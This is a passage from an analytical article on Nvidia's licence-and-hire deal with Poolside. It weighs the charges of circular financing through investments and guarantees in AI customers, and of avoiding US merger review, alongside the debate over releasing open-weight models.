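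The first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Hugging Face and Mistral, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Microsoft (2026) later posted a much longer list. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put it at 235 companies by early August. OpenAI, Google and Amazon had joined by then, though Anthropic is not on the list. Poolside had also joined, at most a few weeks before news of its deal with Nvidia.

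When the letter appeared, Fortune (2026) observed that wider use of open models could increase Nvidia's chip sales. More public money for computing would probably do the same. But AMD and Intel, which want those sales for themselves, also signed. The signatories list competition between chips among the benefits of open weights, and argue that customers should not become locked into a single provider. That position is in tension with Nvidia's hope that Nemotron will keep developers on its hardware.

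The letter also suggests that Huang cared more about people using open models than about whose models they used, as one would expect from someone who sells the chips. A ban on Chinese models would remove Nemotron's strongest competitors from the American market, so a company that mainly wanted Nemotron to win might have welcomed one. But Huang campaigned against restrictions. He may also have worried that a ban on Chinese models would lead to limits on American ones.

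### Weights that nobody can recall

Willison reads the letter as an attempt to stop the government from limiting open-weight models on safety grounds. The signatories admit the risks are "real and distinct". Once a developer releases the weights, it loses control of them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

If a closed model turns out to help people write malware, its developer can block the users responsible, retrain the model or withdraw it. Nvidia could do none of this with a Nemotron model it had already released. It could take down its own copy, but thousands of others would remain, and users can train a model to ignore its safety rules. Nvidia publishes separate models that filter out dangerous content, but a criminal would not install them.

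The signatories reply that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outside researchers can find faults in an open model, and that closed models can also leak or fail without outsiders noticing. They compare open weights with open-source software, which many people consider more secure because anyone can inspect it. The comparison is more helpful for finding faults than for fixing them, because users of open-source software want repairs and install them, while someone misusing an AI model wants to keep the dangerous version.

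A better reply for Nvidia would be that attackers can already download capable Chinese models. The letter doesn't include this argument, perhaps because it would mean mentioning China. Withholding a model no more dangerous than those would do little to hinder attackers, and it would leave defenders to choose between a Chinese model and a closed one. The argument is persuasive while Nvidia's models are no better than the Chinese ones. It fails if Nvidia takes the lead, because its releases would then give attackers abilities they could not get for free elsewhere.

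Nvidia would therefore need to be most careful when its project succeeds, and it would have to test the model before release, while it could still decide to withhold it. In December it announced Model Risk Bench, a set of tools with contributions from Microsoft that helps companies assess the risks of models. These tools can help a bank decide whether to use a model, but they can't stop someone who already has the model from using it.

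### The $26 billion

In March 2026, Wired reported that Nvidia would spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, the figure came from a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and Nvidia executives confirmed the plans. The figure probably overstates what Nvidia had promised to open models, though it is the one people cite most often to show that the company is serious.

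The likely source is Nvidia's quarterly report for the period to 26 October 2025, which lists $26 billion of multi-year agreements to rent computing from cloud providers. Of this, $1 billion was due in the rest of that financial year, $6 billion in each of the next two, and $13 billion after that. The sum and the period both match, but the passage does not mention open models. Nvidia writes that it expects to use the agreements for research and development and for DGX Cloud, its service that provides computing to customers. It adds that providers may reduce or end some of the capacity or sell it to others, in which case Nvidia would owe less.

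Open models must account for some of this computing, and the executives' confirmation to Wired deserves some weight. But Catanzaro and Briski, the executives The Decoder quotes, explain why Nvidia builds models, not how much it will spend. The $26 billion also leaves out costs such as salaries and the computers Nvidia owns. It is best understood as the cost of Nvidia's rented computing, an unknown share of which goes to Nemotron.

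The total has since grown to about $27 billion at the end of January 2026, according to 박, and $29 billion in August, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*. 박 points out that Nvidia is renting back GPUs it sold to the cloud companies.

### Why Nvidia wanted Poolside's team too

Nvidia already had more than 500 technical staff working on its open models in January 2026, according to Interconnects. If all 109 people accept, the team will grow by about a fifth. That would help, but Nvidia could presumably have hired a hundred good engineers for much less than $6 billion.

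Nvidia was short of training environments, which Poolside had spent years building from real codebases. Catanzaro told ByteByteGo that the main limit on better models was the variety of environments in which they practise during reinforcement learning, rather than data or computing power. Nvidia was also looking for such material elsewhere at the time. 박 reports that Prime Intellect, an AI startup, had supplied 300,000 simulated environments for Nemotron 4, and that Cognition, which makes AI coding tools, was in talks to supply coding data.

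The timing also suited Nvidia. In early August it had settled part of the design of Nemotron 4 but had not begun the final training of the largest model. Engineers who had already built models together could contribute sooner than a hundred strangers, who would first have to learn one another's methods. Catanzaro said Nvidia's own model-building groups had once lacked such coordination, working separately and sometimes on overlapping projects, with each group needing its own GPUs.

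The licence probably matters because engineers who moved to Nvidia and rebuilt Poolside's software from memory could expose Nvidia to a trade-secrets lawsuit. With a licence, they can keep using the tools they know. This would also explain why Nvidia accepted a non-exclusive licence. It needed permission to use the Model Factory, but apparently didn't think it was worth paying extra to stop competitors from using it.

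These reasons explain the deal's form better than its price. The licence fee equals the amount Nvidia had committed, as of October 2025, to spend on rented cloud computing in its 2027 financial year. Nvidia could have used the same money to double that computing for a year, if it could find enough capacity to rent.

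## The charge that Nvidia pays for its own demand

Nvidia owns shares in many of the companies that use its chips, and Poolside is one of the smaller ones. Critics call this circular financing. In their account, Nvidia invests in an AI startup or guarantees its debts, and the startup uses the money to buy Nvidia's GPUs or rent them from a cloud company that has bought them. The sales raise Nvidia's revenue and support its share price, which leaves Nvidia with more money and credit for the next investment.

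Felix Wang of Hedgeye Risk Management, an investment research firm, says Nvidia has in effect made its chips "cheaper without really cutting GPU prices". *Nvidia taps Wall Street for $500 billion funding commitment* (Brush, King and Gillespie, 2026) also quotes his warning that demand will now depend more on credit conditions. *The AI industry's favorite lender is back in business* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people call Nvidia the "central bank of AI", and that many critics think its lending leaves the AI boom dangerously exposed to weak companies.

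The critics are right about how the money moves, and Nvidia does little to hide it. But they haven't shown how much of Nvidia's revenue depends on it, and outsiders can't work that out from its published figures.

### How the loop can mislead

Suppose a chip company sells $100 million of chips in one year to customers who pay with their own money. The next year, those customers spend the same amount, and the company also invests $20 million in a startup that spends all of it on the company's chips. Reported sales grow by 20%, although the other customers are spending no more than before.

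The chip company's profit looks better too. At Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%, the startup's chips cost $5 million to make and add $15 million to gross profit. The chip company has paid out $20 million in cash, received it back and spent $5 million on manufacturing, and it also owns shares in the startup. If the startup fails, the company writes off those shares, but the $20 million loss comes later and on a different line of the accounts from the profit on the chips. Over the two years the company has lost only $5 million in cash, but its shareholders could lose far more if they had paid a high price for 20% growth.

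The same investment does no harm if the startup finds paying customers and buys its next chips with its own income. It also distorts little if chips are scarce. If another buyer was waiting for those $20 million of chips, the investment changed who got them but not total sales. The critics' case is therefore much stronger when supply is plentiful.

When Nvidia guarantees a customer's rent or debt, it pays nothing unless the customer defaults. The guarantee leads lenders and landlords to offer better terms, so the customer can afford more chips. Nvidia gets the sales early, while any loss may come years later. That loss would probably come when demand for AI is falling and Nvidia is already selling fewer chips, because that is when customers are most likely to default.

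The argument is weakest where it relies on Nvidia's share price, because a fall in the price would not quickly stop Nvidia investing. The company pays for its investments mostly with cash from its business. According to its quarterly report, its operations generated $74.4 billion in the six months to 26 July 2026. In the same period it spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies and $39.0 billion on buying back its own, and sold about $25 billion of bonds.

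The critics could put more weight on startup valuations. Nvidia recorded $23.7 billion of gains on its shareholdings in those six months, about a sixth of its profit before tax. Roughly $7.5 billion of that came from raising the recorded value of its stakes in private companies. Nvidia does this when it can observe a higher price, such as in a new funding round. If it invests in that round, it helps to set the price used to value its existing stake.

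### Lucent and the telecom crash

Critics often compare Nvidia with the telecom suppliers of the late 1990s. Lucent and Nortel lent money to new phone and internet carriers, which spent it on the suppliers' equipment. By 2000 Lucent had committed about $8 billion to customer financing, roughly a quarter of its annual revenue. It gave one borrower, Winstar, a credit line of up to $2 billion. When investors stopped funding the new carriers, many went bankrupt, including Winstar in April 2001, and Lucent lost customers as well as the money it had lent them.

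By a rough measure, Nvidia has gone further than Lucent did. In its August filing, its guarantees and its commitments to rent data-centre capacity that it expects others to use totalled about $165 billion, more than a third of a year's revenue at the latest quarter's rate. But nearly two thirds of that total is for OpenAI leases that are unlikely to begin before 2028.

Nvidia can also absorb much larger losses than Lucent could. It reported net income of $65.3 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, so less than nine months' profit at that rate would cover the full $165 billion. Losing future sales, as Lucent did, is probably a greater danger to Nvidia than having to honour its guarantees.

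The comparison with the failed telecom carriers is less reassuring for outside lenders. Fibre-optic cable lasts for decades, and other companies later bought the carriers' networks cheaply and used them. GPUs become outdated within several years, so a lender that seized a bankrupt company's chips would have to sell or rent them out quickly.

### The largest arrangements

By the end of July, Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in model developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and its stakes across the AI industry came to about twice that, according to Nolan. It took part in a record 129 venture deals over the past year, up from 49 in 2023, according to Wall Street Journal figures summarised by Dina (2026) in *‘I don’t even need you guys’*. PitchBook, a financial data company, concludes that Nvidia doesn't care which developer wins as long as they all buy its GPUs, according to Axios'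 *Why Nvidia bankrolls its rivals*.

The table lists the main financing arrangements. The amounts overlap, so adding them together would give a meaningless total.

| Arrangement | Amount | Status by early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantees on OpenAI's leases in Ohio | Up to $105 billion | Signed in August; first phase due in the financial year to January 2029 | Nvidia |
| Finance for OpenAI's chip purchases in Ohio | $350 billion | In talks in July; absent from the commitments in Nvidia's August filing | Brush and colleagues |
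| Purchase of CoreWeave's unsold capacity | Up to $6.3 billion | Agreed, running through 2032 | Nolan |
| All agreements to back AI cloud companies' capacity | $36 billion | Agreed, with most payments due from 2027 onwards | Nvidia |
| Deals and partnerships under discussion in summer 2026 | More than $750 billion | Nvidia has signed some and scaled back or paused others | Axios, citing Bloomberg |
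| Financing platform with six Wall Street firms | $500 billion | Announced in August; no completed deals apparent by November | Brush and colleagues |

The OpenAI guarantee, in which Nvidia openly accepts a risk in exchange for chip sales, is the clearest support for the critics. OpenAI is leasing data-centre space in Ohio from SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment company SoftBank. Nvidia will cover defined parts of the rent and power payments if OpenAI defaults. In return, the site will use only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. Nvidia justifies the guarantee by saying that each generation of its chips at the site could bring in $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue, as quoted in Jon Peddie Research's *nvidia financial results for q226 fy27*.

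Nvidia limited that risk, though. It had discussed backing as much as $250 billion, but the signed cap in the filing is $105 billion. Reuters reported a final figure of $120 billion in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress Named Interim CEO After Challenging Huang* (2026), but the filing is the better source. Nvidia expects its exposure to shrink over each 20-year lease, and the guarantees end if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. Nvidia also has an option to support a further 3.8 gigawatts at the site.

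OpenAI might have bought many of these chips without help. But Axios reports that OpenAI now has its own chip for answering users' queries, which gave Nvidia a reason to pay for exclusivity. A guarantee that keeps a competitor's chips out of a building may increase Nvidia's sales even when computing is scarce.

CoreWeave is the best known of the neoclouds, newer cloud companies that borrow heavily to buy GPUs and rent them out. Banks are more willing to lend to CoreWeave because Nvidia has promised to pay for its unsold capacity, which guarantees it some income. Under Nvidia's agreements with AI clouds, it owes less as other customers take up the capacity, and it sometimes receives a share of the cloud company's revenue from those customers. Poolside's failed cluster would have tied Nvidia and CoreWeave together again, since Nvidia would have helped fund a startup that rented Nvidia chips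 from CoreWeave.

The $29 billion that Nvidia has committed to renting computing power for its own research is less troubling, because Nvidia gets to use the machines. But outsiders can't tell how much Nvidia would have rented if it had no interest in helping the cloud companies that buy its chips.

The $750 billion figure is much less firm than any of these because it includes proposed partnerships as well as loans and guarantees. Axios notes that only a portion would be Nvidia's own capital at risk. The figure shows how ambitious Nvidia was in the summer, but it is a poor measure of what the company has promised to pay.

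### The $500 billion platform

On 10 August 2026 Nvidia announced a plan with Apollo, Blackstone, BlackRock, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise $500 billion for its customers. According to a person who spoke to Brush and colleagues, special companies would borrow up to tens of billions of dollars at a time, using computing equipment as security. They would then lease the computing to Nvidia's customers.

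Huang said all the money would come from third parties, but he also wrote that Nvidia might provide support of "up to 25% of an opportunity". The two statements are compatible if Nvidia gives guarantees but lends no cash. If Nvidia supported a quarter of the full $500 billion, it would take on another $125 billion of risk, more than its guarantee for OpenAI.

This makes the platform harder to judge than either side suggests. If BlackRock's clients lend to a data centre without help from Nvidia, they presumably expect to be repaid, so their lending is good evidence of demand. It is much weaker evidence if Nvidia covers the first quarter of any losses. Nvidia has not published the terms, so it isn't clear which losses it would cover, or whether it would cover any in most deals.

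The $500 billion headline figure was partly repackaging, since executives said that many deals already in preparation could count towards it. They gave few details of timing, though the first deals were supposed to reach the market within months.

### Nvidia's defence

Nvidia's investments were small beside its revenue until recently, and its defenders often say they still are. In the six months to July 2025 the company spent $1.2 billion on shares in other companies, about 1% of its revenue. In the same period of 2026 it spent $42.4 billion, or 24%. It put $31.0 billion into private companies in those six months, compared with $17.5 billion into private companies and infrastructure funds in the whole of its previous financial year.

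The circular share of Nvidia's sales could be well below 24% or, less probably, above it. Some of the companies probably buy few GPUs, and those that buy many also pay for staff, buildings and electricity. They may not spend Nvidia's money until much later. But a startup with Nvidia's backing can raise more from other investors and lenders, so a dollar from Nvidia can lead to more than a dollar of chip sales.

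A better defence is that most of Nvidia's customers have income of their own. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that hyperscale customers, the largest cloud and internet companies, provided $60.1 billion in the October quarter, just over half of the total. Companies such as Microsoft and Amazon earn plenty from businesses unrelated to Nvidia. But they also rent computing to OpenAI and Anthropic, so some of Nvidia's investment in those developers probably returns to Nvidia through hyperscale customers as well.

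AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses provided another $47.5 billion in revenue, almost three times as much as a year earlier. This group includes neoclouds, so sales that depend on Nvidia's support are probably concentrated here. But it also includes many companies that buy without that support, and Nvidia doesn't disclose how the revenue is split between the two. The group's membership also changed in the July quarter, when Nvidia moved one company to the hyperscale group.

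Huang argues that Nvidia's customer base is getting broader. In the company's August results he said that a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout", whereas there was now a "golden age of new AI labs". Having more customers protects Nvidia if one of them fails, but less so if many of them rely on the same source of money, because they could all cut their orders when it runs out.

Nvidia and its customers also say that demand exceeds supply. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told reporters in July that "we will remain in this compute shortage no matter what". He has an interest in saying so, since OpenAI wants others to finance its data centres, but Nvidia's sales are some evidence for his claim. Its revenue rose by 20% between the July and October quarters, even though it had started to pause some financing deals. This isn't conclusive, because customers often order chips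 long before they receive them, and money Nvidia had already provided could have paid for many of the sales.

The Journal's reporting gives mixed evidence about demand for Nvidia's chips. In August, according to Dina's summary, Huang told his finance team that big cloud providers planned to use other chips, which left Nvidia with more chip wafers and memory on order than it needed. In October he told neocloud executives in Berlin that he could give all their capacity to Elon Musk. Demand may have recovered by then, or Huang may have been bargaining. Nvidia also raised its commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion during the October quarter. The increase shows that its managers expect to sell many more systems, but customers haven't necessarily ordered them.

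Nvidia forecasts sales of $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027, up from $115.8 billion. Because the quarter has 14 weeks rather than the usual 13, sales per week would grow by only about 4%, a marked slowdown. The forecast leaves out sales of data-centre computing to China and may well be cautious, but it makes the claim of unlimited demand a little harder to accept.

Some doubts about Nvidia concern competition rather than circular financing. Jay Goldberg, whom Axios describes as the only Wall Street analyst recommending that investors sell the shares, says Nvidia "does not have a lock" on the market for chips that run AI models. If he is right, Nvidia could lose sales even if every customer it has funded is financially healthy. It may also be funding customers that will eventually replace some of its chips with their own.

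### Kress's doubts and Huang's return

Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer since 2013, shared some of the critics' worries. In spring 2026 she reportedly questioned how Nvidia chose the startups whose loans it backed and how it valued the guarantees (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress speaks up about recent leadership tumult*). One investor told Nolan that for a while any startup that met with Huang was likely to get funding, which suggests her question about how Nvidia chose startups was fair. The Journal reports that Nvidia reduced its support for OpenAI's Ohio project after she became sceptical of it.

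On 12 November Huang resigned after reports of extramarital affairs, and Kress became interim chief executive, as Revell (2026) reports in *Colette Kress named Nvidia interim CEO*. On her first earnings call as interim chief, she promised to be "disciplined in how we commit capital", according to CNA's *'Business as usual'* (2026). Startups and neoclouds expected much less money from Nvidia. On 23 November the board voted unanimously to bring Huang back, as Orton (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, and Kress became finance chief again.

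Nolan says investors now expect Nvidia to keep financing the industry at its old pace. They may be too optimistic, because Huang had begun to pull back before he resigned. In August he asked staff for a way to judge whether guarantees to smaller companies were worth giving, and by the end of the month Nvidia had paused some deals in progress. In October he told neoclouds to collect payment from customers upfront. Kress no longer has the final say, but she is again finance chief, the post she held when Nvidia cut the OpenAI guarantee.

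Nvidia agreed to pay for Poolside's software and engineers in the same month that it paused other deals. This is slight evidence that it wanted them for their own sake, since a company reconsidering whether to finance its customers would be less likely to spend $7 billion just to sell more chips. The $1 billion for new shares looks more like customer financing, because Poolside could spend it on Nvidia's GPUs.

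### Figures that would settle the argument

How much the charge matters depends mostly on the share of Nvidia's revenue that comes from companies it has funded or guaranteed, including sales that pass through a cloud provider. If that share were 5%, the charge would matter little to Nvidia as a whole, but at 30%, a good part of its recent growth would be in doubt. Nvidia doesn't publish this number or name its largest customers in its filings.

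Even a high share would be harmless if the companies could pay for their computing out of their own sales. To judge that, an investor would need to know how much OpenAI, Anthropic and the neoclouds spend on chips and rent, and how much they earn from customers that Nvidia has not funded. The investor would also have to trace AI startups' payments to neoclouds, which may look like outside income even when the startups are spending Nvidia's money.

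Nvidia does publish some indirect signs, including the $36 billion of AI cloud agreements. If neoclouds find other customers for this capacity, Nvidia's obligation will fall at little cost. If Nvidia has to pay for computing it doesn't need, the neoclouds will have bought more chips than their customers wanted. Falling rental prices for GPUs would be an earlier warning, because neoclouds would probably cut prices before turning to Nvidia for help.

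Another sign is the amount customers owe Nvidia, which rose from $38.5 billion in January to $63.1 billion at the end of July. That is about two months' sales, which isn't alarming for a company growing this fast, although five direct customers owed 70% of it. Nvidia usually expects payment shortly after delivery, but it gives some customers with good credit between 90 days and a year to pay. If unpaid bills start to grow much faster than sales, Nvidia may be relying on easier credit to keep revenue rising.

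Nvidia missed the 4 December deadline for its October-quarter report and disclosed "material weaknesses" in its financial controls (Dina, *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*, 2026). The company blamed senior managers for failing to report relationships and to set the right tone. It has found no resulting errors in its published accounts (Open Magazine, *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Filing as Huang Inquiry Uncovers Financial Control Weaknesses*, 2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission is also reportedly investigating Nvidia's accounting practices, but the scope is unclear. Neither problem is evidence that Nvidia's sales are circular. Because of the delay, however, the August filing is still the latest full account of Nvidia's guarantees, and it covers almost none of the period in which the company is supposed to have become more careful.

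## The charge that the deal avoids merger review

If Nvidia had bought Poolside outright, it would almost certainly have had to notify the US government and wait before completing the purchase. Critics argue that a company can avoid merger review and still get what it wants from a startup by licensing its technology, offering jobs to most of its technical staff and taking a minority stake.

Most of the published criticism is about Nvidia's similar deal with the chip startup Groq, announced in December 2025. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, calls that deal a "quasi-merger", a type of arrangement that splits a startup in two, pays off its investors through the licence and shields the buyer from antitrust enforcement. US senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) wrote in February to the two federal agencies that review mergers, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice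 Department, calling such arrangements "de facto mergers".

Nvidia has reason to be wary of merger review. It agreed to buy the British chip designer Arm in 2020, the FTC sued to block the purchase in December 2021, and Nvidia gave up two months later. But it doesn't always avoid review, since its purchase of Hugging Face is an ordinary acquisition.

The critics are probably right that Nvidia didn't have to report the licence or the job offers. But the $1 billion share purchase may need its own filing, and regulators can investigate the whole deal whether or not anyone has filed.

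### Is Poolside still a competitor?

The founders say the deal is neither an acquisition nor an acquihire. The best evidence for their claim is that Poolside can still license the Model Factory to other companies.

That right may not be worth much without the engineers. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office argues in *Warren, Blumenthal Question Whether NVIDIA’s $20 Billion Groq Deal is Attempt* (2026) that other companies have less reason to license Groq's technology once Nvidia has hired the people who were improving it. The same is true of Poolside. Another developer could still license its code, but would have to learn it with little help.

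Poolside has a better case on control. Its founders still run the company, and none of the reports mentions a board seat or a veto for Nvidia. Nvidia will have some influence as a shareholder, a chip supplier and the licensee paying $6 billion, but much less than an owner would.

The denial is weakest on whether Poolside can still compete. In their joint *Request for Public Comment* (2026), the FTC and the Justice Department express concern about deals that leave a company "intact but not competitively viable". Poolside may have few engineers left, so it seems to fit that description as a developer of coding models.

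It isn't clear that the deal caused this, though. Poolside had lost its cluster months earlier and might have stopped competing at the frontier anyway. US merger law has a narrow defence for failing companies. The parties have to show that the business was close to failure and that they had looked in good faith for a buyer who would harm competition less. Poolside could no longer afford to compete at the frontier, but that doesn't mean it was close to bankruptcy, and nobody has reported that it looked for another buyer.

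### What US law requires

The Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits a company from acquiring "any part" of another's shares or assets if doing so may substantially lessen competition. For decades the government often learned of mergers only after they happened. Since 1976 the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act has required companies to report large deals in advance. Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026) puts the current threshold for most deals at $133.9 million.

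After filing, the companies usually wait 30 days. If the FTC or the Justice Department is worried, it can issue a "second request" for documents and data, which often extends the wait by months. The agency can then clear the deal, negotiate changes or go to court to block it.

The duty to file mainly covers purchases of voting shares and assets. The FTC has long treated an exclusive licence as an asset purchase when the owner gives up both the right to use the technology and the right to license it to others. A non-exclusive licence leaves the owner with both rights, so companies don't normally have to report one, however much it costs. Nvidia's $6 billion licence probably needs no filing, even though it is worth about 45 times the filing threshold.

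Hiring doesn't normally need a merger review either, because a company doesn't own its employees and so can't sell them. Any of the 109 people with offers can refuse to move.

Under section 801.90 of the HSR rules, if companies use a transaction or other device to avoid filing, the agencies disregard the device and apply the HSR Act to the deal's substance. The rule covers only the duty to file, but Warren and colleagues make it sound broader by replacing its references to the HSR Act with "antitrust law" in square brackets when they quote it.

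It would also be hard to use against Nvidia. The agencies would have to show that Nvidia chose the structure to avoid filing, and the structure has innocent explanations. Nvidia needed permission to use the software, and the founders evidently wanted to keep their company. An internal email comparing a licence with a purchase and mentioning antitrust would be much better evidence than the structure alone.

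### The $1 billion share purchase

The share purchase is the part of the deal most likely to need a filing, although it has received little coverage. Its value is more than seven times the filing threshold, so if Nvidia is buying ordinary voting shares, it must file unless an exemption applies.

The most likely exemption is the one for shares bought "solely for the purpose of investment", in section 802.9 of the rules. To qualify, the buyer must hold no more than 10% of the company's voting shares after the purchase and must not intend to take part in its basic business decisions.

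Nvidia may fail the 10% test. Its new shares would make up 7.7% of Poolside, but the limit applies to its total stake, and it has been an investor since 2024. If it owned more than about 2.5% of the company before the deal, its total would exceed 10%. At the valuation of about $3 billion in Poolside's 2024 funding round, a 2.5% stake would have cost roughly $75 million, or 15% of the money raised. Nobody has reported how much of that money came from Nvidia.

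The other condition may be harder to meet. When the FTC issued its rules in 1978, it listed competing with the company as conduct that could be inconsistent with a purely passive investment. Nvidia's Nemotron models compete with Poolside's Laguna. Poolside could reply that it is changing direction and will stop competing with Nemotron, but that argument would support the critics' complaint that the deal removes a competitor.

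Nvidia might also be buying securities that convert into voting shares later. It would then not have to file until it wanted to convert them. The FTC and the Justice Department complain that such a deal may already have removed a competitor by the time they review it. They are considering tighter rules for convertible securities and for the investment exemption.

HSR filings are confidential, so Nvidia may have made one without outsiders knowing. A filing would probably have shown officials the rest of the deal too, since companies have to submit the agreement and certain internal documents about it. But the waiting period might have held up only the share purchase, leaving Nvidia free to take the licence and hire the engineers in the meantime.

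### Can such deals escape review altogether?

TNW writes that licence-and-hire deals avoid the regulatory review a purchase can bring. That is broadly right about advance review, but the Clayton Act also applies to deals that nobody had to report, and the agencies can challenge a deal years after it closes. In January the FTC commissioner Mark Meador said the agency could examine talent deals even when the companies had not reported them, according to Bloomberg's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026).

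Nvidia's $1 billion investment makes the Poolside deal easier to challenge in one respect. If the deal consisted only of a non-exclusive licence and some hires, a government lawyer would first have to persuade a judge that these amount to an acquisition of assets. The investment is plainly an acquisition of shares, and the Clayton Act doesn't require the buyer to gain control. The lawyer would still have to show that the investment harms competition.

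Avoiding advance review is still an advantage. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told MLex (2026) that completed deals can be difficult to unwind. By the time the agency acts, the engineers may have worked for the buyer for a year, and a court can't sensibly order them to return to their former employer.

A fine would do little to discourage Nvidia. The investment firm KKR faces a proposed $250 million penalty for alleged HSR filing violations (Robinson, 2026, *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260*). At its October-quarter rate, Nvidia makes that much profit in just over eight hours.

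### Groq and Enfabrica

Nvidia had used much the same structure twice before, with Groq and with Enfabrica, a startup that designed technology to connect large numbers of AI chips. According to TNW, Nvidia has committed roughly $27 billion across the three deals.

Most accounts put Groq's price at $20 billion, but Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives $17 billion. The Information reported that Groq told its shareholders to expect $17 billion in cash from Nvidia, so the higher figure may include something other than cash. Enfabrica is less well documented, and the details about its staff come from MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news.

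| | Groq | Enfabrica |
|---|---|---|
| Date and reported value | December 2025; $20 billion | September 2025; about $900 million |
| Licence | Non-exclusive, for the design of inference chips | Non-exclusive, for chip-connection technology |
| Staff | Many engineers and hardware designers moved to Nvidia | Some moved to Nvidia; number not reported |
| Founders | Jonathan Ross, founder and chief executive, joined Nvidia | Rochan Sankar, chief executive, joined Nvidia |
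| Nvidia's stake | Took part in a funding round that closed in August 2026 | TNW reports a stake but not its size |
| Later fate | Cloud business continues under new leaders; valued at $3.5 billion in August 2026 | Still operating, according to TNW |

Groq is the stronger case for the critics because it competed with Nvidia's main product. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office estimates that Nvidia already had about 90% of the GPU market, while Groq designed chips that ran trained models using less energy. OpenAI was reportedly considering those chips. Its talks with Groq ended after the licence deal, and it agreed to buy more from Nvidia. Nvidia announced within three months a processor that used Groq's technology, though, so customers may have got a better chip sooner than Groq could have supplied it.

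Poolside had much less market power. It was one of many developers of coding models and had only recently released any to the public. Ferguson told MLex that the market for language models was "so competitive right now", and that companies were more likely to buy technology to improve their products than to eliminate a rival. Even if Poolside's deal is a merger in substance, it may not harm competition.

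This could change if Nvidia keeps buying developers of open models. Stan (2026) writes in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that Nvidia is also in talks with Reflection AI, another American developer, about a takeover or a larger investment. If Nvidia owned Reflection AI and Hugging Face and employed most of Poolside's engineers, regulators would have better reason to worry about competition among open models.

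Microsoft made a deal of this kind with the startup Inflection, and Amazon made one with Adept. Meta's deal with Scale AI is the clearest warning for Poolside's partners. Google and other customers left Scale after Meta bought 49% of it and hired its chief executive, because they now saw Scale as part of a competitor, according to Warren and colleagues.

### The case for these deals

According to Torys, acquihires began as a way to salvage something from failed startups. Defenders can say that licence-and-hire deals still do this, with far more money. Poolside could not afford to continue as it was, and the deal provides for its investors and engineers. Latent Space calls this an "EXTREMELY comfortable golden parachute". Nvidia has similarly defended the Groq deal, saying that it rewards entrepreneurs and benefits consumers.

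An ordinary purchase would have paid Poolside's investors too, so this is mainly an argument for allowing the deal, not for skipping the review. Speed is a better argument for skipping it. Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face in September 2026 and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. A startup that has lost its cluster might lose its best engineers during a wait that long, which could leave the buyer with very little.

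Investors and employees don't always do well from licence-and-hire deals. Groq's were paid at a $20 billion valuation, but The Information notes that some other deals have gone less well, and that such deals leave behind a "stub" of the old company. ProMarket argues that some founders, employees and investors lose out. In any case, merger review is meant to protect competition, and a generous payout to Poolside's shareholders doesn't show that its customers will be better off.

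### What regulators have done

US regulators have become more critical of acquihires in public. In January 2026 Ferguson said the FTC was beginning to examine them, as Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026) reports. In March the FTC's top antitrust official said that some appeared designed solely to avoid merger reporting, according to Koenig's *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (2026).

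That month the FTC and the Justice Department asked for public comments on whether filing rules should cover acquihires and certain non-exclusive licences. Such a rule would be hard to write. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) warns that a loose definition could cover many ordinary business deals that companies don't have to report today. The agencies already receive more than 200 filings a month, and adding every big software licence or team hire would make the few deals that matter hard to find.

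Ferguson said in June that the FTC had got better at finding acquihires before they closed, and was still studying whether its powers were sufficient. He also told companies to stop looking for clever ways around the law, because the agency would no longer hold up legal deals. Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) gives that last claim some support, noting that the agencies cleared or declined to challenge a series of large technology deals in the first half of the year. If companies believe him, they have less reason to choose a licence over a purchase.

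The most important test of this charge is Nvidia's deal with Groq. The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured that deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny and has sent the company a formal request for information, according to a New York Times report summarised by Reuters. The department could fine Nvidia but is unlikely to try to unwind the deal. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, thinks the case may be difficult because officials would have to argue that an arrangement that was not a merger on paper worked as one. If they succeed, the Poolside deal would be an obvious one to examine next.

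European regulators have already accepted a version of that argument. In September 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of most of Inflection's team, together with a non-exclusive licence, was a merger it could review, but cleared the deal because Inflection was not a strong competitor. The European Commission also thought the deal could count as a merger, but dropped the case after an EU court ruling limited its power to take such cases and member states withdrew their requests for a review. The Commission is now encouraging member states to refer acquihires that fall below the usual thresholds, according to Torys.

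The Inflection case is probably the best guide to how the UK would treat Poolside, another small developer most of whose team is moving to a larger company. UK regulators could well find that they have the power to review the deal, then decide that it does little harm. Poolside also has an office in Paris, 杨 notes, and France is already investigating Nvidia on antitrust grounds.

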